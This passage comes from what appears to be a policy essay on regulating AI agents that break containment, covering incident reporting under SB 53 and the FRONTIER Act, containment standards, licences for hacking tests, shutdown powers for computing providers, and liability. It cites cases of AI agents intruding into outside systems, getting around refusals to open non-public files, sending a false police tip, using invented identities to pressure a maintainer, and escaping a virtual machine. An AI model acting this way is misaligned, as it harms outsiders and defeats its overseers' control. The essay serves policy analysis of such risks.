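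A court order is also slow compared with agents that spread across several clusters in about half a day. In an emergency, judges can grant a temporary order within a day or so, but the state's lawyers must first gather evidence and describe what should stop. Courts are better suited to keeping a dangerous programme paused than to interrupting a run, so someone watching the run must have the power to interrupt it.

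### Reporting without harm

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) defends the approach behind SB 53, in which companies design their own safeguards and the government checks their claims. It warns that lawmakers may entrench bad rules if they act early and leave people exposed if they wait. Evidence from company reports is supposed to help them choose, and the paper argues that California will need fuller information about serious incidents. The intrusion supports this argument, because SB 53 was designed to gather evidence but did not require a report about the most important case so far.

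The FRONTIER Act, a proposed federal law, would change what counts as a critical safety incident. Three of its four definitions don't require any harm, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong. Developers would have 72 hours to report an incident, and the government would keep a public register of the largest developers. The main drawback is that if developers must report every attempt to get around a restriction, officials may receive thousands of reports and miss the important one, much as people at OpenAI did in May and June. A rule could reduce the number of reports by asking for immediate ones only when an agent has reached a system outside the developer's control, and for monthly totals of everything else.

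### Containment standards and limits on reach

Lawmakers could require containment. OpenAI, which opposed SB 1047, now supports a step toward this. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company thinks SB 53 should require developers to monitor models in training and testing for conduct that could bypass another party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. OpenAI also wants the law to strengthen protection against models that bypass internal security controls.

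OpenAI's definition would cover the Hugging Face intrusion and probably the Medicare portal case, where an agent got around refusals and opened non-public files. It would miss the false police tip, because the form was open to anyone. It would also miss the invented identities that an agent used to pressure a software maintainer in AISI's test. Neither of these two cases involved confidential information. A definition based on unauthorised effects on outsiders would cover all four cases but would be harder to apply consistently.

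A technical standard can become outdated while companies are still required to follow it. A rule written in 2024 might have required an ordinary virtual machine, which a model broke out of in 2026. Regulators could avoid some of this by specifying the result and letting developers choose the method. For example, they could require that a model in testing be unable to send anything to an outside system. They would then need inspectors who can tell whether developers have achieved the result. Complying would also cost smaller developers a larger share of their income than it would cost OpenAI.

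Limits on reach could depend on capability, so that a model able to break out of common sandboxes could be trained or tested only without live internet access. OpenAI already trains its most advanced models this way, which suggests that a rich company can afford it. But the regulator would have to rely on a measurement of capability, and if a high score leads to expensive restrictions, a developer may choose easy tests or stop testing early. The limit would therefore need outside testers, or a strict default for new, untested models.

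### Licences for dangerous tests

A government could require a licence before anyone tests a model's hacking ability with its safeguards off. The United States already has a similar rule in biology, where laboratories must register with the federal government before they hold certain dangerous pathogens. The licensing body could check the network, the permitted targets and the plan for stopping, ideally by reviewing the developer's safety case. These checks would probably have caught the live connection in Irregular's tests.

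Requiring a licence might also discourage the tests that reveal danger, because a company that never measures its model's hacking ability would not need one, even though the model would be just as dangerous. The law would have to require the tests as well as license them. It would also have to cover government testers, since AISI's exercise led to 19 unauthorised actions.

The need for secrecy makes licensing harder. An application would describe what an unreleased model can do and where its sandbox is weak, information valuable to thieves and foreign governments. SB 53 lets developers redact such details from what they publish, as long as they keep the full version for five years. A licensing body couldn't assess redacted applications, so it would need to keep the full versions secure.

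### Shutdown duties for computing providers

Companies that rent out computing hardware could stop a model when its developer won't or can't. SB 1047 would have required operators of large computing clusters to be able to cut off a customer's training or use of a model. This requirement would be most useful when a model's weights have been stolen and the person running the copy has no interest in stopping it.

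The most serious worry about the power to have a dangerous model switched off is that a government could also use it against a company it dislikes or a service its critics use. Governments have shut down internet access for political reasons, as Egypt's did during the protests of January 2011. Even officials with good motives might act on a false alarm, and a shutdown could cut off hospitals and emergency services that use the same model or machines.

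Legislators could limit the power to order a stop without making it useless. Each order could apply to one named model or customer and expire after 72 hours unless a judge renews it. The law could also require the government to publish the order afterwards and pay for losses if the order was wrong. Training runs and tests are the safest place to start using this power, because few outsiders depend on them and the developer can usually resume from a saved version. An order to switch off a released model should require much stronger evidence.

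### Liability

Lawmakers could make developers pay for any damage their agents do to outsiders, even if the developers took reasonable care. This rule suits an externality well because developers would have to count other people's losses as their own. Officials also wouldn't need to understand sandboxes, since each developer could decide which precautions are worth their cost.

Liability works less well for a developer that can't pay for the damage it causes. Suppose that isolating a test properly costs $5 million and removes a 1% chance of $1 billion in damage. The expected damage is $10 million, so a developer that would have to pay for all the damage should buy the isolation. A company with only $200 million to lose faces an expected cost of $2 million and is better off taking the risk. Lawmakers could require insurance, but insurers have little experience with such losses and might charge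 too much or refuse to cover them.

Strict liability could also penalise developers for looking for incidents. The organisations that had not noticed Claude's intrusions could not have sued unless Anthropic had searched its own records. If developers must pay for every incident they find, their cheapest policy is to delete the transcripts. A law could counter this by requiring developers to keep records of high-risk tests, and by charging them much less for damage they find and disclose quickly than for damage a victim has to discover.
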